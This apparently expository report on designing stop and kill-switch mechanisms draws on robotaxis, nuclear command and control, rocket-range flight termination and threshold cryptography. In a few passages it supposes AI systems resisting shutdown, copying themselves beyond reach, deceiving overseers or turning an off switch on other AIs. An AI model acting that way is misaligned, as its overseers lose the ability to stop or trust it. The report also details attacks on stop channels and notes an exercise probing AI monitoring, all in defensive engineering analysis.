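In the summer of 2023, the activist group Safe Street Rebel found that it could immobilise a driverless car in San Francisco by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. The car stayed put until someone took the cone off. The group was protesting against the spread of robotaxis, partly because the cars kept blocking traffic. Like the complaints against Tor relays, the cone gave a false reason to stop and required no access to the controls.

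An intruder in a robotaxi operator's systems might stop hundreds of cars, while a traffic cone stops only one. Two days after the San Francisco blackout, Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned about hundreds of frozen cars in an earthquake, flood or fire. An attacker could wait for such an emergency, or stop the cars on the bridges at rush hour. Clearing them could also be slow. Pictures of the blackout showed robotaxis blocking one another, and Stanford CIS notes that an operator may have to free them in a particular order.

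Operators can limit this harm by making "park", rather than "halt", the ordinary command for a whole fleet. Waymo did roughly this in December, when it told its cars to pull over and then brought them back to the depots in waves. An attacker who forged a "park" command would still shut down the service but block fewer roads. A "halt" command should remain available for individual cars, because a car about to hit someone needs to stop immediately.

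### When an AI service disappears

Losing an AI model can leave people without a tool they depend on, even if it causes no physical crash. McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that a shutdown could disrupt work around the world and that organisations need a plan for it. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to consider such disruption. The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 was less disruptive than a shutdown could be, because the model had been released only three days earlier and Anthropic's older models kept running.

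How much a customer loses when a model is shut down depends on what the model was doing. Doctors who use it to draft letters can go back to typing them. But if a hospital uses it to pick out urgent scans, its doctors would have to read scans in order of arrival, and a patient with a brain bleed might wait behind 50 routine cases.

Suppose a bank's model checks a million payments a day and passes 1,000 suspicious ones to staff. If the bank shuts the model down, those staff can still check only about 1,000, so the bank has to let nearly all payments through unchecked or hold nearly all of them. Letting them through invites fraud, and holding them leaves customers unable to pay their rent. The bank could allow small payments to familiar recipients and hold the rest, but it would need to have written and tested that rule beforehand.

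A shutdown is likely to come at the worst time for a security team, because an attacker can choose when it happens. Someone planning a break-in has a good reason to get the defenders' model shut down first, unless the defenders have a backup on their own machines, as Hugging Face did in July.

There may also be too few people to take over when a system stops. Waymo's remote operators could handle the usual number of requests, but not a whole district's at once. A hospital might keep five clerks to correct an AI system that does the work of 40. Five may be plenty on an ordinary day, but during a shutdown they could do only an eighth of each day's work, and the rest would pile up. A second AI provider would be a better backup, unless the same order or fault affected both.

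### Stopping by degrees

An operator can often do something less drastic than a full stop. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues that automated vehicles need a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions for different kinds of failure. The same idea applies to AI agents.

A hospital that has to close an operating theatre for repairs might use an agent to move 300 appointments. For each patient, the agent cancels the old slot, books a new one and sends a text message, but it works in batches, so it cancels many slots before booking new ones. When an alarm goes off, it has moved 120 patients, left 40 with no slot, and not started on the other 140.

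| Response | What happens to the 40 patients | What a dangerous agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down to one change a minute | The agent rebooks them in 40 minutes, if it deals with them first | Anything it could do before, but slowly enough for staff to step in |
| Restrict tools to booking only | The agent rebooks them quickly, and staff tell them | Put patients in the wrong slots |
| Finish the current task | The agent rebooks and tells them quickly | Anything, until the task ends |
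| Hand over to a backup | Staff rebook them, in over three hours if one clerk spends five minutes on each | Mislead the staff, if they rely on its account of what it has done |
| Full stop | They have no slot until someone notices | Nothing more through the hospital's systems |

"Finish the current task" needs a precise definition. If the task is the 40 half-finished moves, the agent will finish within minutes, but if it is the whole reorganisation, the agent will also cancel 140 more appointments after the alarm.

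The main objection to the gentler responses is that they give a dangerous system time to act. An agent that makes ten changes a second could make 600 in a one-minute grace period, enough to cancel and rebook all 300 appointments. It might need only one action to copy a password elsewhere. Slowing the agent down could also let it detect that staff are suspicious. The Cruise crash supports this objection. Pulling over is a kind of graded stop, and the software that carried out this supposedly safe manoeuvre had already misread the collision.

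The objection is strong when staff suspect that someone has hijacked the agent or that it is deceiving them. They should cut off its access immediately and find the 40 patients using the hospital's own database rather than the agent's notes. The objection is much weaker when the fault is well understood, for example if the agent keeps choosing a room that is too small. In that case, taking away its power to cancel appointments would protect more patients than a full stop. Staff often won't know in the first few minutes which kind of problem they have, so they have to choose a response based on the severity of the alarm. I expect most hospitals to set the threshold for a full stop badly until they have practised.

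Designing the task better would make the choice easier. If the agent moved one patient at a time, a full stop could leave at most one person without a slot, instead of 40. If it also booked each new slot before cancelling the old one, a stop would leave someone with two appointments rather than none. This is slower, and a full hospital may not have enough free slots to hold two for the same patient. But staff could then stop the agent on a weak suspicion without doing much harm, and an outsider who tricked them into stopping it would achieve little.

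Cars are harder to stop safely, because no shutdown sequence makes it harmless to stop at any moment on a flyover. J3016 gives the example of a vehicle that switches to a second computing module when the first fails and uses it to reach a minimal risk condition. That would work against a broken module, but it would help against an intruder only if the second module ran different software and didn't accept commands over the same link.

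## The always/never problem in nuclear command and control

The people who design and command nuclear weapons have faced a similar choice for more than 70 years, between a control that might fail when needed and one that might act at the wrong moment. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, calls it the always/never dilemma. A weapon must always work when the president properly orders its use, and must never go off otherwise.

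In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Feaver (2017) explained to the Senate why both halves of the always/never problem matter. If an enemy believes that a surprise attack could leave the United States unable to fire back, it has a strong reason to attack first in a crisis. But a single accidental or unauthorised explosion would be a disaster and might also start a nuclear war. Measures that help with one half can weaken the other. If more officers have the power to launch, an enemy can't disarm the country by killing its leaders, but a launch by a confused or disobedient officer becomes more likely.

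### Coded locks and the eight zeros

A permissive action link is a lock that stops anyone from arming or launching a weapon without the right code. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, traces the locks to American weapons stationed in Europe, where Washington did not fully trust its allies. President Kennedy ordered the locks in June 1962. The military strongly opposed them, partly because officers resented the implied distrust and feared the locks would make weapons less reliable. The generals came to accept the locks because they could keep locked weapons closer to the front line without the risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them.

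The lock supports "never" but weakens "always" somewhat, since a crew without the code cannot use the weapon. According to Bellovin, too many wrong codes permanently disable the weapon. This defeats someone trying to guess the code, but it would help a saboteur who only wants to disable the weapon.

Bruce Blair, later a nuclear security scholar, was a launch officer for silo-based Minuteman missiles in the early 1970s. Blair (2004), in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, wrote that Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the missiles, had set their locks to eight zeros so that the locks could not delay a wartime launch. The crews' checklist included making sure that nobody had dialled in any other digit. Robert McNamara, who had insisted on the locks as defense secretary in the 1960s, told Blair he was "absolutely shocked and outraged".

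The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair (2015) replied with a 1973 manual, which said the dials would show eight zeros "under normal conditions", and a launch checklist with no step for changing them. The denial might be defensible on a narrow reading because, according to the manual, turning a switch made a "secure code" available, so the zeros may have been only the resting position of the dials. But Blair also quotes SAC's official history for 1977, which describes a plan to remove the enabling code from the launch centres and send it with the launch order, so crews before 1977 already had what they needed to unlock their missiles, whatever the digits were.

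Bellovin (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, adds that the generals also had a political motive for resisting, since many disliked Kennedy and thought his order showed distrust of the military. Feaver describes a more general "paradox of control", in which tighter restrictions give subordinates more reason to find workarounds that their superiors may not know about. McNamara's reaction fits this pattern well.

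### Two people and two votes

SAC introduced real codes because it wanted to save money by employing fewer crews. Each crew would be on duty more often, so SAC planned to let one officer sleep during a shift. That conflicted with the two-person rule, which requires at least two qualified people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, each able to notice if the other does something wrong. A code sent from outside would compensate for having only one officer awake. Blair says crews had already been sleeping on duty in breach of the rule.

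The rule also governs the launch itself. According to the National Park Service, which preserves a Minuteman launch centre, one officer read out the codes in the launch message while the other checked and repeated them. They then turned two keys together. The switches were 12 feet apart, which was supposed to prevent one person from turning both. Bellovin has read that launch officers found a way to do it by fastening a spoon to one key and pulling it with a string. Even then, the missile needed a second vote from another launch centre or an airborne command post.

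The launch votes guard against both unauthorised launches and failure to carry out authorised ones. According to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*, one crew can't launch alone, but several launch centres can override a crew that tries to block an authorised launch. A second key at the same desk protects only against wrongful use, because either officer can prevent the launch by refusing to turn a key.

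### Sensors and the Goldsboro bombs

Codes and votes restrain people, but they can't prevent a fire or crash from setting off a weapon. Sensors help by checking that a warhead has experienced the physical conditions of its intended flight, such as the right acceleration, before it can arm. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, an official handbook chapter, describes how modern weapons combine this with other protections:

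1. A barrier separates the parts needed for a nuclear explosion from any source of electrical energy.
2. Two independent switches, called stronglinks, control the way through. One opens only after a person enters a particular signal, and the other only after the sensors detect the expected flight.
3. A weaker component, the weaklink, fails early in a fire or crash and leaves the weapon unable to detonate.

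The chance of an accidental nuclear explosion before a weapon receives its arming signals must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in a serious accident. These limits favour "never", so a weapon that goes through a fire should become a dud, even if someone later needs it.

Earlier bombs had much less protection. On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, each with a yield of about four megatons. According to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), investigators from Sandia, a weapons laboratory, found that cords running from the cockpit had pulled out the bombs' safety pins as the aircraft broke up. The cords were there so that the crew could pull the pins during an attack.

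One bomb then went through almost the same sequence as in a real attack. Its pressure switches operated, its parachute opened, its batteries came on, and the impact sent a firing signal. It did not explode because one switch was still set to "safe". The other bomb's parachute failed to open. The impact turned that bomb's switch to "armed" but also broke the contacts the switch needed to work.

The safety switch on the first bomb worked, so the safeguards partly succeeded. But according to a Sandia film quoted in *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013), the same kind of switch had been operated by mistake or by accident in more than 30 other incidents. The other safeguards all failed because falling out of a broken aircraft produced much the same sensor readings as being dropped on a target. This is a good argument for requiring a separate signal of human intent, as modern weapons do.

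### When leaders are dead or out of reach

Strict central control can also prevent a proper launch if the people at the centre are dead. Declassified studies described in Blair (2014) concluded that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill America's leaders and destroy their means of sending orders. President Eisenhower had prepared for this by authorising some top commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if, for example, the Soviet Union attacked the United States and nobody could reach the president.

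*First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) shows that Eisenhower revised the instructions himself to reduce the risk that a commander would assume the authority to use nuclear weapons because of an accident or false information. That authority lasted only until the commander could contact the president or a successor. It could still have led to a nuclear response to a large conventional attack on American forces abroad.

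The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee retaliation if its leaders could no longer give orders. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes it as automatic and largely irrevocable, with little chance to prevent escalation once it was triggered. Feaver says that every generation of American strategic leaders has considered it foolhardy to remove people from the launch sequence altogether.

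Advance authority and Perimeter both serve the "always" requirement, but they make wrongful use more likely. *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux, 2023) argues that giving lower-level commanders launch authority early in a crisis raises the risk of nuclear use even if neither side crosses an established red line. Advance authority and Perimeter also share a weakness with the machine that halts when it stops receiving a signal, because lost contact can have more than one cause. A commander who can't reach the president may not know whether the president is dead or communications have failed.

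### Applying the dilemma to an AI stop

For an AI stop, "always" means that the stop works whenever an authorized person orders it for a good reason. "Never" means that nothing else can halt the system. The safeguards used for nuclear weapons have rough counterparts for AI stops.

| Nuclear safeguard | Mainly serves | Counterpart in an AI stop | Main risk of the counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded lock | Never | The stop command needs a secret key | Nobody can find the key in an emergency |
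| Two keys | Never | A second person must approve | The second person doesn't answer |
| Flight sensors | Never | The provider's own records must confirm the danger | The records miss it |
| Other crews can override a refusal | Always | Other staff can order a stop that one manager blocks | More people can cause a wrongful stop |
| Advance authority | Always | An on-call engineer can act alone | Someone deceives the engineer |

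In the United States, only the president can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Authority over an AI off switch is much less settled. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists as open questions who should control a national or international "Off Switch" for AI and what the chain of command would be.

PC Gamer's *AI kill switches have been proposed by several academic institutions* reports on a paper that likened permissive action links to an AI control under which several outside regulators would have to approve certain training runs. That control is closer to the nuclear lock than a lock on an AI stop command is, because a weapon stays inert without its code and a model would stay untrained without approval. A lock on a stop command has the opposite default, since a dangerous AI system keeps running if the code is missing.

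### Where the analogy breaks down

A nuclear launch can't be undone, but an AI provider can reverse most stops by restoring the service. It can therefore tolerate far more wrongful stops than the one-in-a-billion limit for weapons would suggest. Some stops do permanent harm, as when the Stryker attacker erased employees' devices. But failing to stop an AI may well be the irreversible mistake, for example if an agent copies itself to computers that its operator can't reach. An AI provider may therefore do better to accept some needless pauses to avoid missing a necessary one, which is the reverse of weapons design, where some duds are accepted to avoid an accidental explosion.

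A pause can also give people time to think. Feaver argues that the best nuclear reforms would give the president and advisers longer to decide, as long as the weapons remained usable. An AI provider can often get that time by pausing first and investigating afterwards. A brief chance to overrule a machine is much less useful. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* recounts how an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people aboard. The system's operators had a minute to override it but trusted it to be right.

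Nuclear weapons also sit idle for decades, while many AI systems are in constant use. A country loses little by keeping a missile inert today as long as it could still launch tomorrow, but shutting down an AI system immediately harms everyone who depends on it. However, constant use makes a stop easier to test. A provider can rehearse one on part of its service and measure how long it takes, whereas nobody can rehearse a nuclear strike all the way to the explosion.

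The most serious difference is that an AI system may be able to influence its own controls, and so cause a missed stop of itself or a wrongful stop of something else. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) warns that an advanced AI might resist being switched off because shutdown would prevent it from achieving its objectives, and might spread itself so widely that no central switch could stop it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that a misaligned AI could use the off switch to shut down other AI systems.

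Unlike fires and lightning, people look for gaps between safeguards, and a capable AI system might too. Axios reports that the research nonprofit METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which have since been patched. The attackers were people, so their success doesn't show that a model would try the same thing, but it does show why a kill switch shouldn't depend entirely on software or records that the AI system can change.

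### The expected-loss formula

A simple formula puts both failures on the same scale:

**Expected loss = q·m·L + (1 − q)·w·C**

The terms describe a fixed period, such as a day or a year:

- ***q*** is the chance that a stop is needed during the period, and **1 − *q*** is the chance that it isn't.
- ***m*** is the chance that a needed stop fails or comes too late.
- ***L*** is the loss from that missed stop, including any harm to outsiders.
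- ***w*** is the chance of a wrongful stop in a period when no stop is needed.
- ***C*** is the cost of the wrongful stop, including any damage while the system is down and during the restart.

The first product is the expected loss from missed stops, and the second is the expected loss from wrongful ones. Requiring a second person to approve each stop would probably reduce *w* but increase *m*. If *w* falls by Δ*w* and *m* rises by Δ*m*, the requirement is worthwhile when (1 − *q*)·Δ*w*·*C* is greater than *q*·Δ*m*·*L*. When real emergencies are rare, a wrongful stop is possible in almost every period, so even a small *w* matters. A very large *L* can still outweigh this and justify a stop that is easy to trigger.

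The provider can't treat these quantities as fixed, because they affect one another. An attacker can raise *w* and choose the moment when *C* is highest. An AI system that interferes with its controls raises *m* precisely when someone needs to stop it. Frequent wrongful stops can also raise *m*, because staff may be tempted to bypass the mechanism.

The estimates may also be poor. A 1959 Sandia study called nuclear safety "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages", but in the mid-1970s the laboratory's experts still could not calculate how unsafe some weapons were in certain accidents, according to the National Security Archive. AI providers have much less experience, and people who disagree about catastrophic risk will assign very different values to *q* and *L*. They could still agree on improvements that reduce *m* without raising *w*, such as repairing an unreliable stop channel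 or training the staff who use it.

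## Authenticating a stop command and sharing the power to send it

A remote stop has counterparts to a missile's coded lock and paired keys, but both have to work through a message. The receiver has only that message to check, so it must show who sent it and what they meant. If the message is just a signed "stop", an attacker could replay it against any machine that trusts the same sender.

### Seven fields of a stop message

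Suppose an AI provider wants to pause one customer's agents, which run on a group of servers. A well-designed stop command would have seven fields, each of which defeats a different attack.

| Field | Example | Attack it defeats |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Server group 7 | Sending a stop meant for one system to another |
| Action | Pause | Changing a pause into something worse, such as an erase |
| Scope | One customer's agents | Widening the stop to every customer |
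| Issue time | 14:02:10 | Using an earlier stop to undo a later restart |
| Expiry | 14:03:10 | Intercepting a stop and delivering it days later |
| Counter | 118 | Sending the same stop twice before it expires |
| Signature | Calculated from the other six fields and a secret key | Forging a message or altering any field |

A stop command needs both the counter and the expiry time. If an attacker records stop 118 while jamming the channel, the receiver never gets that number, so without an expiry time it would still accept the command as new a week later. Without the counter, the attacker could replay the command several times within the minute it remains valid.

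The receiver should update its stored counter only after verifying the message's signature. Otherwise an outsider could send a forged message numbered one million. The receiver would reject the forgery but store its number, and would then reject every genuine stop command with a lower number. The stored counter also has to survive a power cut, or a reboot would make old messages usable again.

These checks can cause missed stops too. An attacker who sets the receiver's clock forward by an hour makes every genuine stop look expired. A command that stays valid for a minute tolerates more clock error than one that lasts a second, and the sender can keep issuing fresh copies until the system confirms that it has stopped.

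### Codes, signatures and where to keep the keys

The signature field can hold a message authentication code, which works like the checksum on the American end-of-train link but with a secret added. In the earlier example, the sender of 472 appended the last digit of the digits' sum. Suppose the sender and receiver also share the secret numbers 7, 3 and 9, and multiply the digits by them before adding. Then 4 × 7 + 7 × 3 + 2 × 9 = 67, so the sender appends 7 and transmits 4727. An outsider who knows the method but not the secret numbers has to guess the last digit of a forged message, and is right one time in ten. With a real code of 128 bits, a guess succeeds about once in 3 × 10³⁸ attempts. A real code also keeps its secret safe from an eavesdropper who collects many messages, whereas in this example a handful of messages would be enough to work out 7, 3 and 9.

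With a digital signature, the sender signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which can't create one.

The choice between authentication codes and digital signatures affects what a thief gains by opening up a receiver. With an authentication code, the receiver holds the same secret as the sender, so the thief can command every other device that shares it. A company can give each device its own secret, but with a fleet the size of Stryker's it would then have to protect 80,000 secrets. With digital signatures, the thief finds only a public key, which can't be used to sign commands. The receiver still has to prevent anyone from replacing that key with their own. Signatures also take more computing power and are longer than authentication codes, and the extra length matters on a slow radio link.

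Companies often keep a private key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs messages without releasing the key. An attacker then has to steal the device or take over a computer that has permission to use it. Taking over the computer is usually easier, and the module will sign a malicious stop command as it would a genuine one.

### How rocket ranges do it

Rocket ranges need stop commands to be authenticated and almost certain to arrive. When a rocket or drone veers off course, a safety officer may have only seconds to end its flight before it threatens a town, but the same command received by mistake destroys a healthy vehicle.

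On 29 March 1999, a Global Hawk, a $45 million American drone flying from Edwards Air Force Base in California, was high enough to pick up a signal from a transmitter at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. Flight International reported that the transmitter was being tested for Global Hawk flights the following month. The two ranges did not routinely coordinate their frequencies. Time's *The Pentagon Capers* describes how the drone shut down its engine, erased classified data and set its flaps for a death spiral.

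Flight termination normally takes two commands, one to arm the system and one to terminate the flight. Requiring both protects against random noise, but according to NASA's *Inadvertent activation of a flight termination system (FTS)* (1999), the drone received both commands from the other range. A target field in the commands that the drone could check would have prevented the crash, provided the two ranges used different identifiers.

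In a second accident, on 9 November 2001, an inadvertent command destroyed a STARS missile about 55 seconds into a normal flight. NASA's *Inadvertent Activation of a Flight Termination System on an Army Owned Missile* (2001) reports that the failure occurred during a handover from a ground transmitter in Alaska to one on an aircraft. Both transmitters belonged to the mission, so authenticating the sender might not have saved the missile.

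The two accidents, along with recommendations from NASA's inspector general, led to a replacement that sends encrypted digital messages with error correction. Tow (2011), in *Advanced Command Destruct System (ACDS) Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)*, describes the older systems, which send patterns of audio tones, as "secure but not encrypted". Tow and Arce (2008), in *Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)*, report a demonstration in which engineers used the new system to terminate an air-to-air missile. Production equipment first flew in July 2010, more than 11 years after the Global Hawk crash.

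The link to the vehicle runs only one way, so any proof that a command is new has to come from the message itself. On a two-way link, the receiver could send a random number and require the sender to include it in the reply, which would prove that the reply was new. *Flight Termination Command Authentication Using Block Encryption* (Arce, 2002) discusses how to authenticate commands without a return channel.

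The encrypted receivers use a counter to reject old commands. In the US Army Test and Evaluation Command's *Enhanced Flight Termination Receiver (EFTR) Range Certification Testing* (2011), each command also carries numbers for the range, transmitter and vehicle. A receiver passes only if it ignores an arm command with the wrong vehicle or transmitter number, a terminate command without a prior arm command, and a command numbered 40 after one numbered 60. Gaps in the numbering are acceptable, so losing some messages doesn't lock out later ones. The receiver must also accept an arm command numbered 31 after rejecting a terminate command numbered 32, which confirms that rejected messages don't advance the counter.

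Under the procedure, technicians also load the receiver with the same key as the transmitter's encoder and store the devices that carry the keys in a locked room or bin. After the tests, they erase the receiver's key and confirm that the receiver no longer responds.

### Making sure the command arrives

The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), which American test ranges share, requires a termination system to have a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 with 95% confidence. Proving this by testing alone would take 2,995 successes in a row, which is impractical for a system that destroys its vehicle. The standard therefore treats the requirement as met if the builder follows its rules for design, component tests and pre-flight checks, so the 0.999 is an engineering judgement rather than a measured success rate.

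The rules for the radio link are easier to test. An encrypted receiver may miss at most one message in 10,000, and a new message can arrive every 20 milliseconds. If misses were independent, the chance of missing three in a row would be one in a trillion. In 95% of directions around the vehicle, the signal must also be about 16 times stronger than the minimum for reliable operation. That margin helps against noise and weak jamming, but a strong enough jammer could still block every message.

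Some vehicles therefore terminate themselves when they lose the command signal. The Range Commanders Council allows designers to link two receivers so that both must lose the signal before either acts. A single broken receiver is then unlikely to destroy a healthy vehicle. A genuine terminate command still needs only one working receiver, so linking them doesn't make the command less likely to work. A jammer that blocks both receivers would still cause a wrongful stop.

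The standard is stricter about missed stops than wrongful ones. No single failure may prevent termination while the range is responsible for safety, but a single failure may cause an unwanted termination if it doesn't endanger people and the vehicle's owner formally accepts the risk to the mission. This makes sense because a wrongful stop destroys the owner's rocket, while a missed one could kill people who never agreed to the flight. The range's safety staff operate the termination console, so an owner who wants to save the rocket can't delay the command.

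Autonomous systems end the flight without a radio command when onboard software finds that the vehicle has broken preset limits. This leaves no command to forge, but someone might feed the system a false position. The standard requires at least two independent tracking sources, and an autonomous system may replace the radio command only with specific approval.

### Splitting a key among several people

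Under k-of-n authorisation, at least *k* of *n* key holders must approve a stop, which keeps one person from misusing a key. A simple version requires a second administrator to approve the stop in a management console, but an intruder who controls the console's software may be able to bypass this check. Cryptography can move the check to the receiver, which will reject any command that too few key holders have approved.

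In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key. Suppose the secret is 7 and any three of five people should be able to recover it. The organiser chooses a random curve that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 2*x* + *x*², and gives each person one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 15), (3, 22), (4, 31) or (5, 42). Only one curve of this type passes through any three of the points, so three people can work out where it crosses the axis. With the first three points, the calculation is 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7. Two points fit infinitely many such curves, which cross the axis at different places. Real systems do the arithmetic using remainders after division by a large prime number, so that two points reveal nothing about the secret.

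To use the key, somebody has to combine the shares on a computer, and malicious software on that computer could copy the whole key. The attacker could then sign stop commands without anyone else's approval.

Threshold signatures avoid this by never assembling the key. FROST, a method that the Internet Research Task Force published as RFC 9591 in 2024, works in two rounds:

1. Each participating holder generates secret random values for this signature and sends a coordinator the matching public values, called commitments.
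2. The coordinator sends everyone the stop message and the full set of commitments. Each holder uses their key share to calculate a partial signature.

The coordinator then combines the partial signatures into one ordinary signature, which the receiver checks with one public key. A coordinator can't forge a stop alone but can block one by refusing to combine the partial signatures. FROST also requires everyone who starts a signing attempt to finish it. If one of three holders drops out after the first round, the others have to start again with a replacement. An emergency system should therefore have a spare coordinator and a short time limit for each attempt.

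### Five key holders, five possible rules

Suppose each of five holders has a 5% chance per year of having their key compromised and a 90% chance of being reachable in an emergency. An attacker who controls enough keys causes a wrongful stop, and a legitimate stop fails when too few holders are reachable. If the holders are independent, the chances are as follows.

| Approvals needed | Wrongful stop, per year | Missed stop, per emergency |
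|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.046% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

For three-of-five, there are ten possible sets of three keys, so the chance that the attacker gets exactly three is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.113%. Adding the chances of getting four or five keys brings the total to about 0.12%.

Suppose the system needs stopping in one year out of 1,000 (*q* = 0.001) and a wrongful stop costs $50 million (*C*). Under the expected-loss formula, wrongful stops cost an average of about $11.3 million a year with one-of-five and about $58,000 with three-of-five. But three-of-five is 0.855 percentage points more likely to miss a needed stop. One-of-five is therefore the better choice only if a missed stop would cost more than about $1.3 trillion, which is the annual saving of $11.2 million divided by 0.001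 × 0.00855.

This comparison can mislead because two-of-five beats three-of-five once a missed stop costs more than about $132 billion, while one-of-five becomes the best of the five rules only above about $23 trillion. Someone worried about a very expensive missed stop should therefore try lowering the threshold from three to two before letting any holder act alone.

These figures are illustrative, and the answer depends heavily on *q*. If the system needed stopping in one year out of ten, two-of-five would become better than three-of-five at about $1.2 billion. People who expect frequent AI emergencies should therefore prefer lower thresholds, even if they agree with others about the cost of each failure.

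The assumption that holders fail independently matters just as much. Suppose all five use the same brand of phone, which has a 1% yearly chance of a flaw that exposes every key. The chance of a wrongful stop under three-of-five rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Under five-of-five it rises from 0.00003% to 1%, more than 30,000 times as high. No approval rule can bring the risk below that 1%. Similarly, if all holders rely on one messaging service, an outage could block a needed stop, and the emergency itself may cause that outage. Holders need different devices, different ways to communicate and, ideally, different employers.

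### Lost keys, slow approvers and coercion

Losing a key share makes a missed stop more likely, with no immediate sign that anything is wrong. If one of five holders loses their share, a three-of-five scheme becomes three-of-four, and the chance of a missed stop rises from 0.86% to 5.2%. If two lose theirs, it rises to 27%. After a third loss, nobody can send a stop at all. Regular drills in which every holder signs a harmless test message would reveal a loss early, while enough holders remain to issue a replacement share.

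An attacker can also accumulate stolen shares over time. If each holder has a 5% yearly risk of compromise, the risk over five years is 23%, and the chance that an attacker collects three of the five shares is about 8%. Refreshing the shares every year lowers that five-year chance to about 0.6%. A refresh makes old shares useless but keeps the same public key, so nobody has to update the receivers.

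Key holders who can be reached may still respond too slowly. If each holder independently has a 60% chance of answering within five minutes, a system that needs three of five approvals will miss that deadline about 32% of the time, compared with about 1% for a system that needs only one. A company could require one approval for a short pause and three for an action that destroys data. On-call rotas would also help, as long as the people on duty hold key shares themselves.

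An attacker might also threaten or bribe the holders. Causing a wrongful stop takes *k* cooperative holders, while blocking a needed one takes *n* − *k* + 1. Both take three people under three-of-five, but under five-of-five a single frightened holder can block every stop. Spreading holders across several places makes it harder for criminals to reach enough of them, and spreading them across countries makes it harder for one government to compel them, though approvals may then take longer.

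The signing service is probably a more attractive target than the holders. An intruder could show all five holders "pause server group 7" while their devices sign "erase everything". Each holder therefore needs to see the fields being signed on a device that the service doesn't control. An intruder who got one message signed could give it the highest counter value, and the receiver would then reject every later stop. Limiting how far the counter may jump would prevent this, as long as the limit allows for messages lost in normal use.

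### Weaknesses in deployed cryptography

Everything so far assumes that the attacker can't break the cryptography itself. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and pose no immediate threat to the public. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist attacks by quantum computers.

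Owners of remote-stop receivers can't yet tell whether the discovery affects them. CircleID's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Cryptographic Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* notes that the companies have not disclosed which algorithms are weak, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that they will not publish their methods. The weaknesses may lie in public-key methods, including digital signatures, but this is only an inference from the advice to switch to the post-quantum standards, which replace those methods.

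If an attacker could work out a private key from its public key, sharing the private key among five people would no longer help, because the attacker could forge a valid stop command without involving any of them. This is the most extreme form of the shared weakness, since it affects every holder and every receiver at once.

Three days before the announcement, Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which seven other technology companies also signed, backed US government advice to switch as soon as possible. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027. A company can update its own servers much faster than an owner can update receivers on cranes, trains or satellites, which may stay in service for decades and have no room for a new algorithm.

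If a receiver can take updates, its owner has to install the new public key while the old signatures are still trustworthy, because the update itself relies on a signature. Once attackers can forge the old signature, they can send their own update, and an engineer may have to visit every device. After installing the new key, the owner must make the receiver reject old signatures, or the upgrade gives no protection. An expired stop message is worthless, unlike an encrypted email, which an attacker can store now and read after a later breakthrough. Owners therefore have until attackers can forge the old signatures to finish the upgrade, but nobody outside a small group knows how long that is.

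The size of post-quantum signatures is another obstacle. Ed25519, a common signature method, produces 64-byte signatures. The smallest signature under ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, is 2,420 bytes. The Army's encrypted termination link carries 7,200 bits a second, so the Ed25519 signature would take 0.07 seconds to send and the ML-DSA signature 2.7 seconds, which is too long when a rocket is heading towards a town. FROST also needs replacing, because it uses elliptic-curve mathematics that a large quantum computer could break. The simplest substitute is for the receiver to check three separate post-quantum signatures, which total more than 7,000 bytes.

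Authentication codes, which are much shorter, may therefore remain the better choice on slow links. They still need sound algorithms. Honeywell's *EFTR80-1*, a product page for a termination receiver, lists Triple DES, which NIST stopped approving for encrypting new data after 2023. The danger to a short flight is probably small, because a well-known attack on Triple DES becomes practical after about 34 gigabytes of data under one key, and this link would take more than a year to carry that much. A receiver that kept the same key for decades could carry enough data for the attack.

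New algorithms can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used an AI model to significantly weaken HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. The attack does not affect any production system. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on the Cryptography Engineering blog, the attack on a weaker version of HAWK runs in a few hours, recovers keys and can sign chosen messages. A similar attack on the signatures that authenticate a remote stop would let an attacker forge any stop command.

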